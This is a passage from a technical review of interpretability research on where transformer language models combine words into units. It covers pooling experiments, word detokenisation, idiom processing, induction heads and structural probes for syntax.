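The formula also does not describe how the model computes its vectors, since a standard transformer has no step that takes the tensor product of a word and a role. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky and colleagues show that one can build transformers that carry out symbolic programs exactly. This makes it more plausible that a trained transformer could process a tensor-product code, but they note that their work concerns what transformers can compute,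 not what they learn.

The formula leaves out any meaning that depends on two words together, which is its most important omission for composition. Like simple addition, it gives "small" the same contribution whatever the noun is, so it can represent that "small" describes "elephant" but not how big a small elephant is. It also has no term for the product of −6 and 3, so once the formula has replaced the input vectors, GPT-OSS has to compute the product while it writes the answer. The rewriting tasks never require a combined meaning, since a model can turn a sentence about a clever gardener into the passive without determining what makes a gardener clever.

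## Whether phrases are assembled at a particular layer

Constituent surgery does not show at which layers a model combines the meanings of words. Aljaafari and colleagues looked for a layer by which models have finished assembling words and phrases. They merged the token vectors of each word or phrase into one vector at a chosen layer and counted how many answers the model then got wrong. Merging caused the most errors in early and middle layers, and they concluded that composition is distributed across layers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model may still need a phrase's separate token vectors after assembling it.

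### How constituent pooling works

The method is called constituent-aware pooling and has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt up to a chosen layer.
2. Sort the tokens into groups. At the word level, a group is the pieces of one word. At the phrase level, a parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence) supplies the groups.
3. Replace the vectors in each group with a single vector.
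4. Run the remaining layers on the shorter sequence.

If a prompt has K tokens and group i runs from token sᵢ to token eᵢ, the new length is

G = K − Σ(eᵢ − sᵢ).

For example, "a barking mammal is called a" has eight tokens if the tokeniser splits "mammal" into "m", "amm" and "al". Merging the vectors for those three tokens into one leaves six vectors.

Aljaafari and colleagues tried four ways of merging. The table shows what each one does to three pieces with the vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 5).

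| Method | Rule | Merged vector |
|---|---|---|
| Max | largest value of each number | (2, 5) |
| Mean | average of each number | (1, 2) |
| Sum | total of each number | (3, 6) |
| Last token | keep only the final vector | (1, 5) |

Of the pooling methods considered here, only last-token pooling always keeps a vector that the model computed. In a left-to-right model, the final token's vector is also the only one that can reflect every token in the group.

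Aljaafari and colleagues assume that merging should barely reduce accuracy once a model has formed a stable unit. If accuracy falls sharply, they infer that the model had not yet formed one.

### Tasks and models

The prompts came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. In the definition task, the model reads a definition followed by "is called a" and has to supply the word. In the other two tasks, it reads a word followed by "is a synonym of" or "is a type of" and has to complete the phrase. For example, "cat" followed by "is a type of" should lead to "animal". Every answer is a single token.

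The results cover eight models, all small by current standards, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters: two sizes of GPT-2, three of Qwen2.5, two of Llama3, and Gemma-2B. Aljaafari and colleagues tested each model only on prompts that it answered correctly without pooling, so every model's baseline accuracy is 100%. This made some test sets small. GPT-2 small, for example, answered only 2.59% of 7,753 synonym prompts correctly, which left about 200 for testing.

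### What happens when words are merged

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama3-8B lost on definitions when its word pieces were merged at different depths.

| Depth | Max | Mean | Sum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.49 | 24.99 | 24.94 | 99.97 |
| 25% | 20.02 | 5.87 | 5.74 | 94.57 |
| 75% | 7.31 | 3.40 | 3.54 | 60.40 |
| Last layer | 2.80 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 8.41 |

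Most of the loss from mean pooling disappears by a quarter of the way through the network. This fits the patching evidence from Llama2-7B that early layers combine the pieces of a word. The pattern is less consistent in other models. Gemma-2B lost 16.20 points with mean pooling at 25% depth but 31.03 at 75%.

The losses were much larger on the other two tasks. On synonyms, mean pooling lowered Llama3-8B's score by 99.90 points at 1% depth, 83.50 at 25%, 50.55 at 75% and 9.96 at the last layer. A synonym prompt has only one informative word, whereas a definition has several, so the model can often predict the answer from a definition even if one of them is damaged.

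Aljaafari and colleagues see the last-token results as evidence against the common assumption that a unit's last token sums up its meaning. They write that the losses exceed 90% in early layers across models. That is true of Llama3 and Gemma, but GPT-2 and Qwen lost only 15 to 23 points on definitions at 1% depth.

The difference may have little to do with meaning. Word pooling removed about 10% of token positions from Llama3's definition prompts and 9% from Gemma's, but only 3% from those of GPT-2 and Qwen. Llama3 has a much larger vocabulary than GPT-2, so it should split fewer words and lose fewer positions. One possible explanation is that input to Llama3 and Gemma normally begins with a special token that marks the start of a text. If the procedure grouped this token with the first word, last-token pooling would delete it, and many models rely heavily on its vector. One extra merge in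 a 15-token prompt would remove about 7% of the positions, roughly the difference between the models.

Another result suggests that word pooling merged more than word pieces. Word pooling should not change a prompt in which every word is one token. Yet after word pooling, Gemma-2B answered that "voice" is a type of "noise" instead of "sound", even though its large vocabulary very probably includes every word in the prompt. The prompts are printed with quotation marks around the word, so the procedure may have merged the marks with it. If so, some of the large losses on synonyms and types came from mixing words with punctuation.

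### What happens when phrases are merged

Phrase pooling did far more damage. With mean pooling on definitions, Qwen2.5-3B lost 94.37 points at 1% depth, 89.89 at 25%, 74.71 at 75% and 62.21 at the last layer. Aljaafari and colleagues left out the results for Llama3 and Gemma because those models had become practically unusable.

At the last layer, the model only has to turn the vector at the final position into a prediction, so unfinished phrases cannot explain the loss there. Mean pooling mixes that vector with the others in its phrase, such as those for "is" and "called", which directly corrupts the answer. Last-token pooling does not change that vector, and Qwen2.5-3B lost only 2.38 points with it at the last layer. At 75% depth, the model lost 39.90 points with last-token pooling, about half as much as with mean pooling.

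The phrases may also have been very long. When Aljaafari and colleagues checked their parser, they used its default level, which divides a sentence only into its largest parts. If the experiments used the same level, "a small domesticated mammal is called a" would become two vectors, one for the whole definition and one for "is called a". A model could represent "small domesticated mammal" as a unit and still fail when all its information about the definition has to fit into one vector.

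The parser correctly identified 95.6% of the largest parts of ordinary sentences from another dataset. It may do worse on these prompts, which are unfinished and sometimes ungrammatical, such as "make an effort or attempt is called a".

### Why an assembled phrase can fail the test

Suppose that by layer 5, the vector at "small" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector at "elephant" is (0, 1, 1), where the last number indicates that a small elephant is still a large animal. Mean pooling turns the two vectors into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If a later neuron responds only when the last number is above 0.8, it doesn't respond to the pooled vector, and the model gets the answer wrong even though it had assembled the phrase before pooling.

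Last-token pooling would keep (0, 1, 1) but delete the vector at "small", which the model may still need. In "a small elephant and a large one", for example, "one" stands for "elephant" without "small", so it helps to keep the two words separate even after combining them. McCoy and colleagues' local edits suggest that GPT-OSS does something like this, since it seems to retrieve words from their original positions.

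Pooling can also preserve the information in a phrase before the model has assembled it. If "small" is (1, 0) and "elephant" is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1). Both words can be recovered from this sum, so a later layer can combine their meanings for the first time.

Good results in late layers are also ambiguous because the model may no longer be using the activations at earlier tokens. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "Two months from January is". They added a vector to the activation at "January" that pushed it towards another month. This changed the prediction strongly in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and had little effect after that. In the last third, they could change the prediction by editing at the final token instead. The same switch appeared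 in tasks about days of the week and clock times.

If the same holds for definitions, merging a definition's tokens late in the network should do little harm, whether or not they formed a unit. But Llama3-8B still lost half its synonym answers when the tokens were merged at 75% depth, so either the switch must come later in some tasks or merging must do some other kind of damage.

Pooling therefore measures how much the later layers depend on having separate vectors, but it does not locate the layer where a model combines words.

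### The controls

Pooling also creates vectors and sequences that the model has never met in training, and any such disturbance could lower accuracy. Aljaafari and colleagues ran three controls on the definition task, using models that they had first trained further on that task:

- Norm-preserved pooling rescales each merged vector to match the length of the originals.
- Broadcast pooling copies the merged vector back to every position in its group, so the sequence keeps its length.
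- Random grouping merges tokens without regard to word boundaries.

The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four ways of merging.

| Pooling | Gemma-2B, 25% depth | Gemma-2B, 75% | Llama3-3B, 25% | Llama3-3B, 75% | GPT-2 large, 25% | GPT-2 large, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By word | 67.4 | 80.5 | 68.9 | 85.1 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| Norm-preserved | 58.5 | 80.0 | 67.1 | 82.9 | 95.0 | 96.6 |
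| Random groups | 23.8 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 77.1 | 37.0 | 77.9 |
| Broadcast | 21.2 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 9.7 | 6.2 |

Rescaling the vectors made little difference except in Gemma-2B at 25% depth, where it made things worse. The length of the merged vectors is therefore not the main problem.

Random grouping hurt performance more than word grouping in every case. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the losses reflect sensitivity to linguistic structure and not just unfamiliar activations. But the comparison also counts against their broader conclusion, because if merging the pieces of a word is relatively harmless, those pieces probably already function as a unit at a quarter of the network's depth.

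Both readings assume that the random groups were as large and as numerous as the word groups. Aljaafari and colleagues don't explain how they formed the random groups in either the main text or the appendix, and the two sets don't appear to have been matched. The eight definitions in the tables of examples average nine words, so a typical prompt has perhaps 15 tokens. Word pooling in GPT-2 removes 3% of the positions, which is 0.45 merges per prompt. At most 45% of the prompts can then change, so accuracy can't fall below 55%. With random groups, GPT-2 large's accuracy fell to 37.0%. Unless the prompts were much longer than the examples, random grouping must have merged more tokens than word grouping, which would lower accuracy whichever tokens were merged.

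The same calculation casts doubt on the broadcast results. Broadcasting uses the same groups as word pooling, so it should also leave at least 55% of GPT-2's answers intact. An accuracy of 6.2% suggests that the procedure changed something besides the vectors of split words. Aljaafari and colleagues read the result as evidence that models rely on detailed features at each token, but building on that interpretation is risky until someone explains the low figure.

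There is no random control for phrases, where the losses were largest. A fair control would merge neighbouring tokens into groups of the same sizes as the real phrases, but with boundaries in the wrong places. In "the small elephant slept", it might merge "elephant slept" instead of "small elephant". If merging real phrases did less damage, that would be evidence of phrase-like units, even if both kinds of merging did a lot of damage.

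Merging also shifts the positions of later tokens, and Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the loss. Broadcasting should have separated this effect from the others, but its results are too puzzling to do so.

### Whether larger models are more fragile

Aljaafari and colleagues report that pooling reduces performance more in larger models. Within model families, however, this depends on the task and the depth. The table shows the points lost with mean pooling of words, from the smallest to the largest model in each family.

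| Models | Definitions, 25% depth | Synonyms, 75% depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, large | 2.74, 4.94 | 94.23, 27.59 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | 4.21, 4.45, 8.59 | 66.32, 22.21, 69.60 |
| Llama3 3B, 8B | 8.08, 5.87 | 39.30, 50.55 |

On definitions, GPT-2 and Qwen fit the claim, but Llama3-8B lost less than Llama3-3B. On synonyms, GPT-2 large did far better than GPT-2 small, and Qwen shows no steady trend. Aljaafari and colleagues attribute Llama3-8B's advantage to a greater capacity to preserve relationships between features. By that reasoning, larger models should be more robust in general.

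Comparisons between families are even harder to interpret, since pooling merged about three times as many positions in Llama3's definition prompts as in GPT-2's. The test sets also differ. Llama3-8B answered 25.17% of its definition prompts correctly before pooling, while GPT-2 small answered 7.10%. A stronger model's test set probably includes harder prompts, which the model is more likely to get wrong after a small disturbance. Testing all the models on prompts they can all answer would remove this problem.

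Further training on the tasks usually reduced the drops in performance, sometimes by a lot. Mean pooling of phrases at 75% depth lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 64.60 points before training and by 14.72 after. Aljaafari and colleagues still attribute the remaining fragility to the architecture, because training did not remove it. But none of this training used pooled activations, so it cannot show what a transformer could learn if it were trained with pooling.

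### The argument that models put off combining words

To explain why early pooling hurts most, Aljaafari and colleagues propose that training gives models a reason to defer integration, meaning that they pass tokens along separately and combine them later. Their argument uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. It runs roughly as follows:

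1. Training rewards the last layer for containing information about the next token and does not directly reward earlier layers for doing so.
2. Tokenisers reduce redundancy between neighbouring tokens, so neighbours share little information, and merging them early loses a lot.
3. The model therefore does better to keep tokens separate at first and combine them over many layers.

The mathematics changed between versions. Let R_p, R_q and R_r be the activations at three layers, from earliest to latest. In an earlier version, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2024), in *Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs*, stated that

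I(R_p; R_q) < I(R_p; R_r),

so that the latest layer would reveal more about the earliest one than the layer between them does. The published version has

I(R_p; R_r) ≤ I(R_p; R_q),

which orders the two layers the opposite way.

The published inequality is correct. It is the data processing inequality, a theorem about any chain in which each step depends only on the one before. If layer q has lost a piece of information about layer p, layer r cannot recover it from anywhere else. The earlier inequality cannot hold for such a chain.

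However, the correct inequality does not favour late composition. Suppose layer p holds the results of two coin tosses, which is 2 bits, and the model has to work out whether they match, which is 1 bit. One model compares the results at layer q and copies the answer to layer r. Another copies both results to layer q and compares them at layer r.

| Model | I(R_p; R_q) | I(R_p; R_r) |
|---|---|---|
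| Combines at q | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Combines at r | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Both models satisfy the inequality, so it can't explain why a network would follow one rather than the other. It also applies only to all token positions taken together. At a single position, information can increase with depth, as it does when an attention head copies information about "small" to the position of "elephant".

The claim about redundancy is also incomplete, because merging two vectors can lose information even when they share a lot of it. If one piece of a word always has the vector v and the other has −v, each vector can be computed from the other, but their average is zero. Two vectors that share no information can still be added without loss if they lie in separate subspaces. The loss depends on how the model arranges the information, which mutual information does not measure.

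Training adjusts every layer according to its effect on the final prediction. If combining "small" and "elephant" at layer 3 improves that prediction, training can strengthen the combination there. The training objective therefore does not imply that early layers will leave phrases for later layers to combine.

The remaining part of the hypothesis is the empirical claim that models keep information about separate tokens well into the middle layers. The pooling results are consistent with this. Keeping that information would also be useful in a left-to-right model, which processes each word without access to the later text that may refer back to it. But a model could keep tokens separate and still have already combined them at the last token of the phrase. The first version of the paper went further, suggesting that traditional compositional representations "do not exist in any particular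 stage" of a standard transformer. The published version makes the weaker claim that composition is not reliably localised to any fixed layer. This may well be true, but pooling can't establish even this weaker claim.

### Evidence from other methods

A better test would follow the combined information as it arrives at the phrase's last token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* does this for a three-word trigger that makes the 32-layer model Gaperon switch to another language. Patching all the trigger's tokens restored the switch almost completely from layer 0 onwards, because together they contain all the necessary information. But the information reached the trigger's last token only during layers 3–7.

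Within those layers, attention heads appear to join the pieces of each word first and then gather the three words. The pieces had to be in the right order, but the trigger still worked for most orders of the words, except a full reversal. Patching single heads showed that several contribute, so composition in this case is localised in a range of layers and distributed over heads. However, the trigger is a fixed signal, which a model can recognise without combining the meanings of its words. For a phrase like "small elephant", word order and meaning both matter, so composition may happen in different layers.

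The location can also vary between grammatical structures in the same model. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) compares several syntactic contrasts in 13 models. The contrasts could be detected over a broad range of layers, but the causal effect of patching was concentrated near one layer. For one construction, two related contrasts peaked at different layers in all 13 models. Averaging over many structures could therefore make composition look spread out even if each structure was composed within a narrow range of layers. Aljaafari and colleagues average over thousands of prompts with different structures, so their results could hide such a pattern.

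Older work on models that read in both directions, such as BERT, found a rough order in which lower layers specialise in word forms and local syntax, and higher layers in longer-range relations, such as which noun a pronoun refers to. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) summarises these findings and notes that the order is not rigid, because later information about the context can lead a model to revise an earlier decision about a word. Grammatical errors also tend to be detectable in earlier layers than errors of meaning. On this view, composition is distributed over layers because it consists of several tasks.

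Two other studies divide the network into stages without testing phrases. *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) approximated each layer by a matrix and found that the middle layers of GPT-2, Llama and a DeepSeek model pass on information along fewer directions than the layers before and after them. The middle layers might be compressing words into more abstract units, but the number of directions does not show what those layers represent.

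Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, switched off attention at every position except the last, from a chosen layer of Pythia-410M onwards. Predictions generally changed less when the starting layer was later, and the pattern differed between two words of the same prompt. Some of this decline is inevitable, because starting at layer 20 of 24 affects far fewer layers than starting at layer 2. The curves also come from only two prompts. They are compatible with early mixing of words but do not identify a layer where the mixing ends.

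The strongest evidence that composition is concentrated in the middle layers comes from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They recorded how strongly each attention head responded while a model solved ten mathematics problems. A head scored high on composition if it and another head together carried information that neither carried alone. In Qwen3-8B, most of the high-scoring heads were in the middle layers. Removing high-scoring heads from Gemma3-12B-IT lowered its accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing the lowest-scoring heads lowered it least.

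This score uses only the length of each head's output vector and leaves out the direction, which would hold most of the information about words. The heads it picks out may matter for solving mathematics problems without combining any phrases.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to linguistic structure. The sequences "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share the pattern ABBA but no words. The researchers trained a probe on one vocabulary to recognise such patterns from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other. It did best in the middle layers, where the identity of individual words was harder to recover. Middle layers therefore seem to add information about how words are arranged that does not depend on which words they are. Interpreting "small elephant" also requires knowledge about elephants, and this experiment does not test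 where a model uses that knowledge.

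## Split words and idioms that come to act as single units

The best evidence that composition happens in a small part of the network comes from units smaller than a phrase. Llama-2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. The model has to combine these pieces into something that behaves like one word, which researchers call detokenisation. This happens mostly in early layers, and the result usually appears at the word's last token.

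### A whole word at its last token

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama2-7B distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 words that the tokeniser splits and made nonwords by shuffling their pieces. A simple classifier given only the vector at the last token distinguished words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy, at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, accuracy reached only 61%. The signal therefore depends on the word being complete, not just on its pieces often occurring together.

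They then split words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". In more than 80% of cases, by layer 15 the vector at the last piece matched the original word's input embedding better than it matched any other token's. For words with a typo, the figure was about 40%.

Words that the tokeniser always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues put the last token's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5–7, the model wrote out all the pieces correctly in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed whichever layer the vector came from. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon, a stored set of words that extends beyond the tokeniser's vocabulary but does not cover every word.

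A vector that simply listed the pieces would also pass the repetition test, since McCoy and colleagues' decoders recovered entire sentences from the vector at a full stop. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) provide evidence against a plain list in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify the token at a position and the tokens around it. At the last token of a split word or a name like "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on both that token and the ones before it fell rapidly in early layers. Other tokens did not show the same drop.

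Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure, but the vector must still hold some information about the pieces if the model can write them out from it. That information is probably in a form that a general-purpose linear probe cannot read, as we would expect if the vector identified the whole word and later layers worked out the spelling.

Erasure is also an unreliable sign of a unit. Feucht and colleagues used it to search 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences that Llama-2-7b treats as units. They found about 1,800, of which 44.9% were split words or names, but missed more than 98% of the split words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences found were words or names, although some of the others were set phrases.

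### How attention and MLPs join the pieces

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention gathers the pieces at the last token and the MLPs then retrieve the word. In two-token words, attention from the second piece to the first was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%. To test the MLPs, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word. These came from about 5% of the layers, but removing them cut recovery of the word from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

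When Kaplan and colleagues split country names into several tokens, the model still gave the right capital 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 41% when they removed the matching MLP outputs, and to 74% when they removed random ones.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined the gathering step in GPT-2 without running the model. The vector that enters GPT-2's first layer is a token embedding e plus a position vector p. If we leave out a rescaling and some bias terms, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is

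(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ) = eᵢWeⱼ + pᵢWpⱼ + eᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWeⱼ,

where W is a fixed matrix for that head. The first term depends only on the two tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues could calculate it for every pair in the vocabulary. When the current token is "iens", head 7 gives its two highest scores, out of 50,257 tokens, to "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top scores include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

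Across the vocabulary, head 7's scores separated common pairs from others with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. Together, the scores and the position terms direct attention to a nearby token that is a likely partner. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain how the model avoids merging a whole word with the word before it.

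*Inside the LLM Word Factory*, which located the first transfer of information in Llama2-7B at layer 1, separates the two steps more cleanly. It measures success by how closely the vector at the last piece, near the end of the network, matches the vector for the unsplit word. Some splits work much better than others. "Po" plus "or" gives a vector close to that of "poor", but "err" plus "or" gives a poor match for "error". Because both end in "or", the difference must come from what attention brings from the first piece. "Fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od" share a first piece, so attention brings nearly the same information in both.

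In pairs like "poor" and "error", patching the layer 1 attention output from a successful split into a failed one closed 53% of the gap. In pairs like "folder" and "food", the same kind of patch closed only 1%, while patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Some of that MLP effect may not be composition, because the MLP's output also reflects which second piece it received. Three heads accounted for much of the attention effect. Patching them together closed 39% of the gap, more than the sum of their separate effects.

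The transfer is strongly localised, since a few heads in one layer do much of it. The second step is less localised. Removing the layer 1 MLP output lowered the match from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the layer 0 MLP output lowered it by about as much.

Words split into more pieces need more layers. Two-piece words were 80% of the way to the successful result by layer 2, and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces relaying information from the first. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested. They took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

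*Inside the LLM Word Factory* also challenges the idea that the MLP looks up a stored word. The match improved smoothly as the researchers scaled the MLP's output up from zero, and they argue that a lookup would produce a sudden step. But they scaled the output after the MLP had produced it. Adding half of a retrieved vector would also move the result part of the way, so the experiment does not rule out a lookup.

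### Copying by token and copying by word

If a word's last token holds the whole word, later components should be able to use the word without its pieces. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found concept-level attention heads that do this when a model copies earlier text. These heads attend to the end of the next word and carry information about the whole word, while token-level heads attend to the next token to be copied. When "waxwing" is split into "w", "ax" and "wing", a concept-level head can raise the probability of "ax" before the model has written "w".

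To find out what each kind of head contributes, Feucht and colleagues removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept-level heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing token-level heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either intervention because it could copy them in both ways. Without its 32 strongest token-level heads, the model paraphrased sentences it had previously copied exactly. The results were similar in two other models but less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

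Concept-level heads seem to carry meaning more than spelling. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 such heads while the model translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote "child" in Chinese.

A model can therefore combine the pieces of a word at its last token and still use them separately later, through a second route that pooling would disrupt.

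### Why keeping only the last token can still fail

Aljaafari and colleagues found that Llama3-8B lost nearly all its correct answers when they kept only each word's last token in the earliest layers. This is consistent with the evidence for local assembly. In Llama2-7B, a word's last token has received nothing from the earlier tokens before layer 1, so deleting the earlier tokens at that point destroys information that the model has not yet moved to the last one.

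The losses a quarter of the way through the network are harder to explain, because most words should be assembled by then. Llama3-8B still lost more than 90 points there. Shifted token positions are unlikely to be the main cause, because Qwen2.5-3B also uses rotary encoding and lost only 18 points. Accidental deletion of the start-of-text token remains a better explanation for Llama3.

Qwen's smaller loss of 18 points still matters. Word pooling merged as few tokens in Qwen as in GPT-2, so it probably changed at most 45% of the prompts. If so, at least two in five of the changed prompts failed.

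Some of these failures may come from words that the model never assembles properly. The studies of detokenisation often use names that the model knows or common words that researchers split artificially, whereas a tokeniser mostly splits rarer words. Models can fail to assemble even the artificially split words. After "advance" plus "d", Llama2-7B predicted "raft", as if the "d" had started the word "draft". *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to detokenise many candidate words in low-resource languages, and that the problem is much worse in smaller models.

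When a model recognises a word, one vector can replace all its pieces. Kaplan and colleagues converted the last-token vectors of such words into new input embeddings. They briefly trained two matrices to adjust these embeddings and left the rest of Llama2-7B unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model then predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% before the change and 47.3% with embeddings based on the average of the pieces. This result supports word-like units much more strongly than pooling counts against them, but it covers only words that passed the repetition test.

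### How models process idioms

Idioms present a similar problem at the level of whole phrases. The model must store the figurative meaning of "kick the bucket", to die, but also keep the literal meaning available for sentences in which someone actually kicks a bucket.

*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) studied eight English idioms in Gemma 2-2B, comparing the vector at the last token of each with the vector for a plain paraphrase. By layer 4, "That was a piece of cake" had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with "That was easy", while variants such as "That was a slice of cake" stayed below about 0.45. Patching showed that attention between the idiom's words mattered mainly in layers 0–2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3–5. Nearly all of this took place at the final token.

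Head 0 of layer 2 contributed substantially to six of the eight idioms. The table shows how strongly the final word's query matched each verb's key in this head, before the scores were converted into attention weights.

| Final word | kicked | hit | missed | faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| sack | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
| boat | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| music | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

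Each noun matches its own verb best, so the idioms share a head but not an "idiom" direction within it. The match isn't exact, since the scores for "buckets" and "pail" with "kicked" averaged 66. Other components must help distinguish the idiom from similar phrases. Gomes measured similarity between vectors, not the model's answers, so these results don't show how much the head affects what the model writes.

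*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured Llama3.2-1B's predictions using 245 idioms. After "He would kick the bucket because he was so", words like "old" and "sick" suggest the figurative reading, and words like "angry" suggest the literal one. The paper scored each reading by the total probability of 20 such words.

Replacing the attention output at the idiom's tokens with an average had the clearest effect in layer 1, where the figurative score fell by 0.30 and the literal score rose by 0.16. MLPs also mattered mostly in layers 0–3, and the early layers were important in three other models too. Oh and colleagues also patched 20 heads and the early MLPs from the idiom into a literal paraphrase. This raised the figurative score by 0.17 on average, while patching random components did almost nothing. The effect varied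 greatly between idioms, however, with a standard deviation of 0.49.

The model kept the literal reading alongside the figurative one. From the middle layers, the vector at "because", the word right after the idiom, favoured the figurative meaning. The literal meaning reached the final prediction mainly by a direct route from the idiom's tokens. When Oh and colleagues blocked literal information on that route, the literal score fell by up to 0.25. Blocking figurative information there lowered the figurative score by at most 0.10.

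Context affects the balance between an idiom's literal and figurative meanings. When an earlier sentence required the literal reading, the early layers still retrieved some of the figurative meaning, but attention in layers 3–7 then shifted the result towards the literal meaning.

### What a stored unit implies about localisation

A model's weights must contain information specific to each idiom or arbitrarily split word that the model treats as a unit. Researchers can look for this information even if it is spread over several layers. Kaplan and colleagues call the inner lexicon "soft" because a model may build a word from several vectors and retrieve it in more than one layer.

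A model could learn a separate match between "kicked" and "bucket", but it may have no such match for "small elephant". With 1,000 adjectives and 10,000 nouns, there are 10 million possible pairs, most of which the model will rarely or never see in training. The fact that early layers recognise familiar sequences is therefore little evidence of where a model combines words into a new phrase.

The distinction between retrieving a stored word and applying a rule is not always sharp. "Eating" has a regular meaning that a model could build from "eat" and "ing", so Kaplan and colleagues' MLP experiment does not show which the model did. Nonwords made from shuffled pieces don't settle this either, since they have no meaning to compose.

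In one comparison in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, patching attention at layer 1 closed about 51% of the gap for split words but only 6% for pairs of ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". This suggests that the mechanism is largely specific to assembling words. However, "the" and "a" change the meaning of "cat" very little, so comparing "small elephant" with "large elephant" would be a better test, especially if it also measured which inferences the model draws.

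Idioms also let researchers compare a stored meaning with a composed one for the same words. When Oh and colleagues disabled early components at the idiom, the figurative reading weakened and the literal one often strengthened. Some of that gain may be probability lost by words that fit the figurative reading. But the literal reading also reached the prediction by a largely different route, so different components probably retrieve an idiom's figurative meaning and compose its literal one.

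## Subspaces, neurons, heads and weights that carry sentence structure

To interpret a phrase it has not stored as a unit, a model has to work out which words belong together. In "the cats that chase dogs sleep", the subject of "sleep" is "cats", even though "dogs" is next to the verb. Researchers have looked for the directions, neurons, attention heads and weights that track such relations. They usually find that a small share of these parts matters most, but how small depends heavily on which kind of part they count and where they set the cutoff.

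### Syntax trees in a small subspace

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "cats chase dogs", both nouns depend on "chase", so each noun is one link from the verb and two links from the other noun. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a model's vectors contain such trees. Their structural probe multiplies the difference between two words' vectors by a matrix B and takes the squared length of the result:

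d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B, which is the same for every sentence, to bring d as close as possible to the number of links between the words in the tree. Suppose B puts "chase" at (0, 0), "cats" at (1, 0) and "dogs" at (0, 1). The squared distances are then 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns, which matches the tree. Squaring helps because the squared lengths of perpendicular steps along a path add up to the squared distance between its ends.

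In BERT-large, the probe recovered up to 82.5% of the links in newspaper sentences. Linking each word to the next one recovers 48.9%. A tougher baseline, which mixes context into word vectors by passing them through a network with random weights and no training, recovered 59.8%. Much of the tree structure in BERT's vectors therefore comes from training.

Hewitt and Manning also limited how many dimensions B could keep. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 in BERT-large. This is close to the expected minimum, because an exact tree for a sentence of n words needs n − 1 perpendicular directions, or 49 for 50 words. The tree is thus localised in direction, in a subspace with roughly a tenth of the vector's dimensions.

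Distances between words don't show who does what. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have trees of the same shape, with each noun one link from the verb. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) also use direction. Their polar probe trains one matrix so that the distance between two words shows whether they are linked, and the direction from one to the other shows the type of link. Links of the same type should point the same way, perpendicular to links of other types. If subjects always lie along the first axis from the verb and objects along the second, "cat" is at (1, 0) relative to the verb when the cat chases and at (0, 1) when it is chased.

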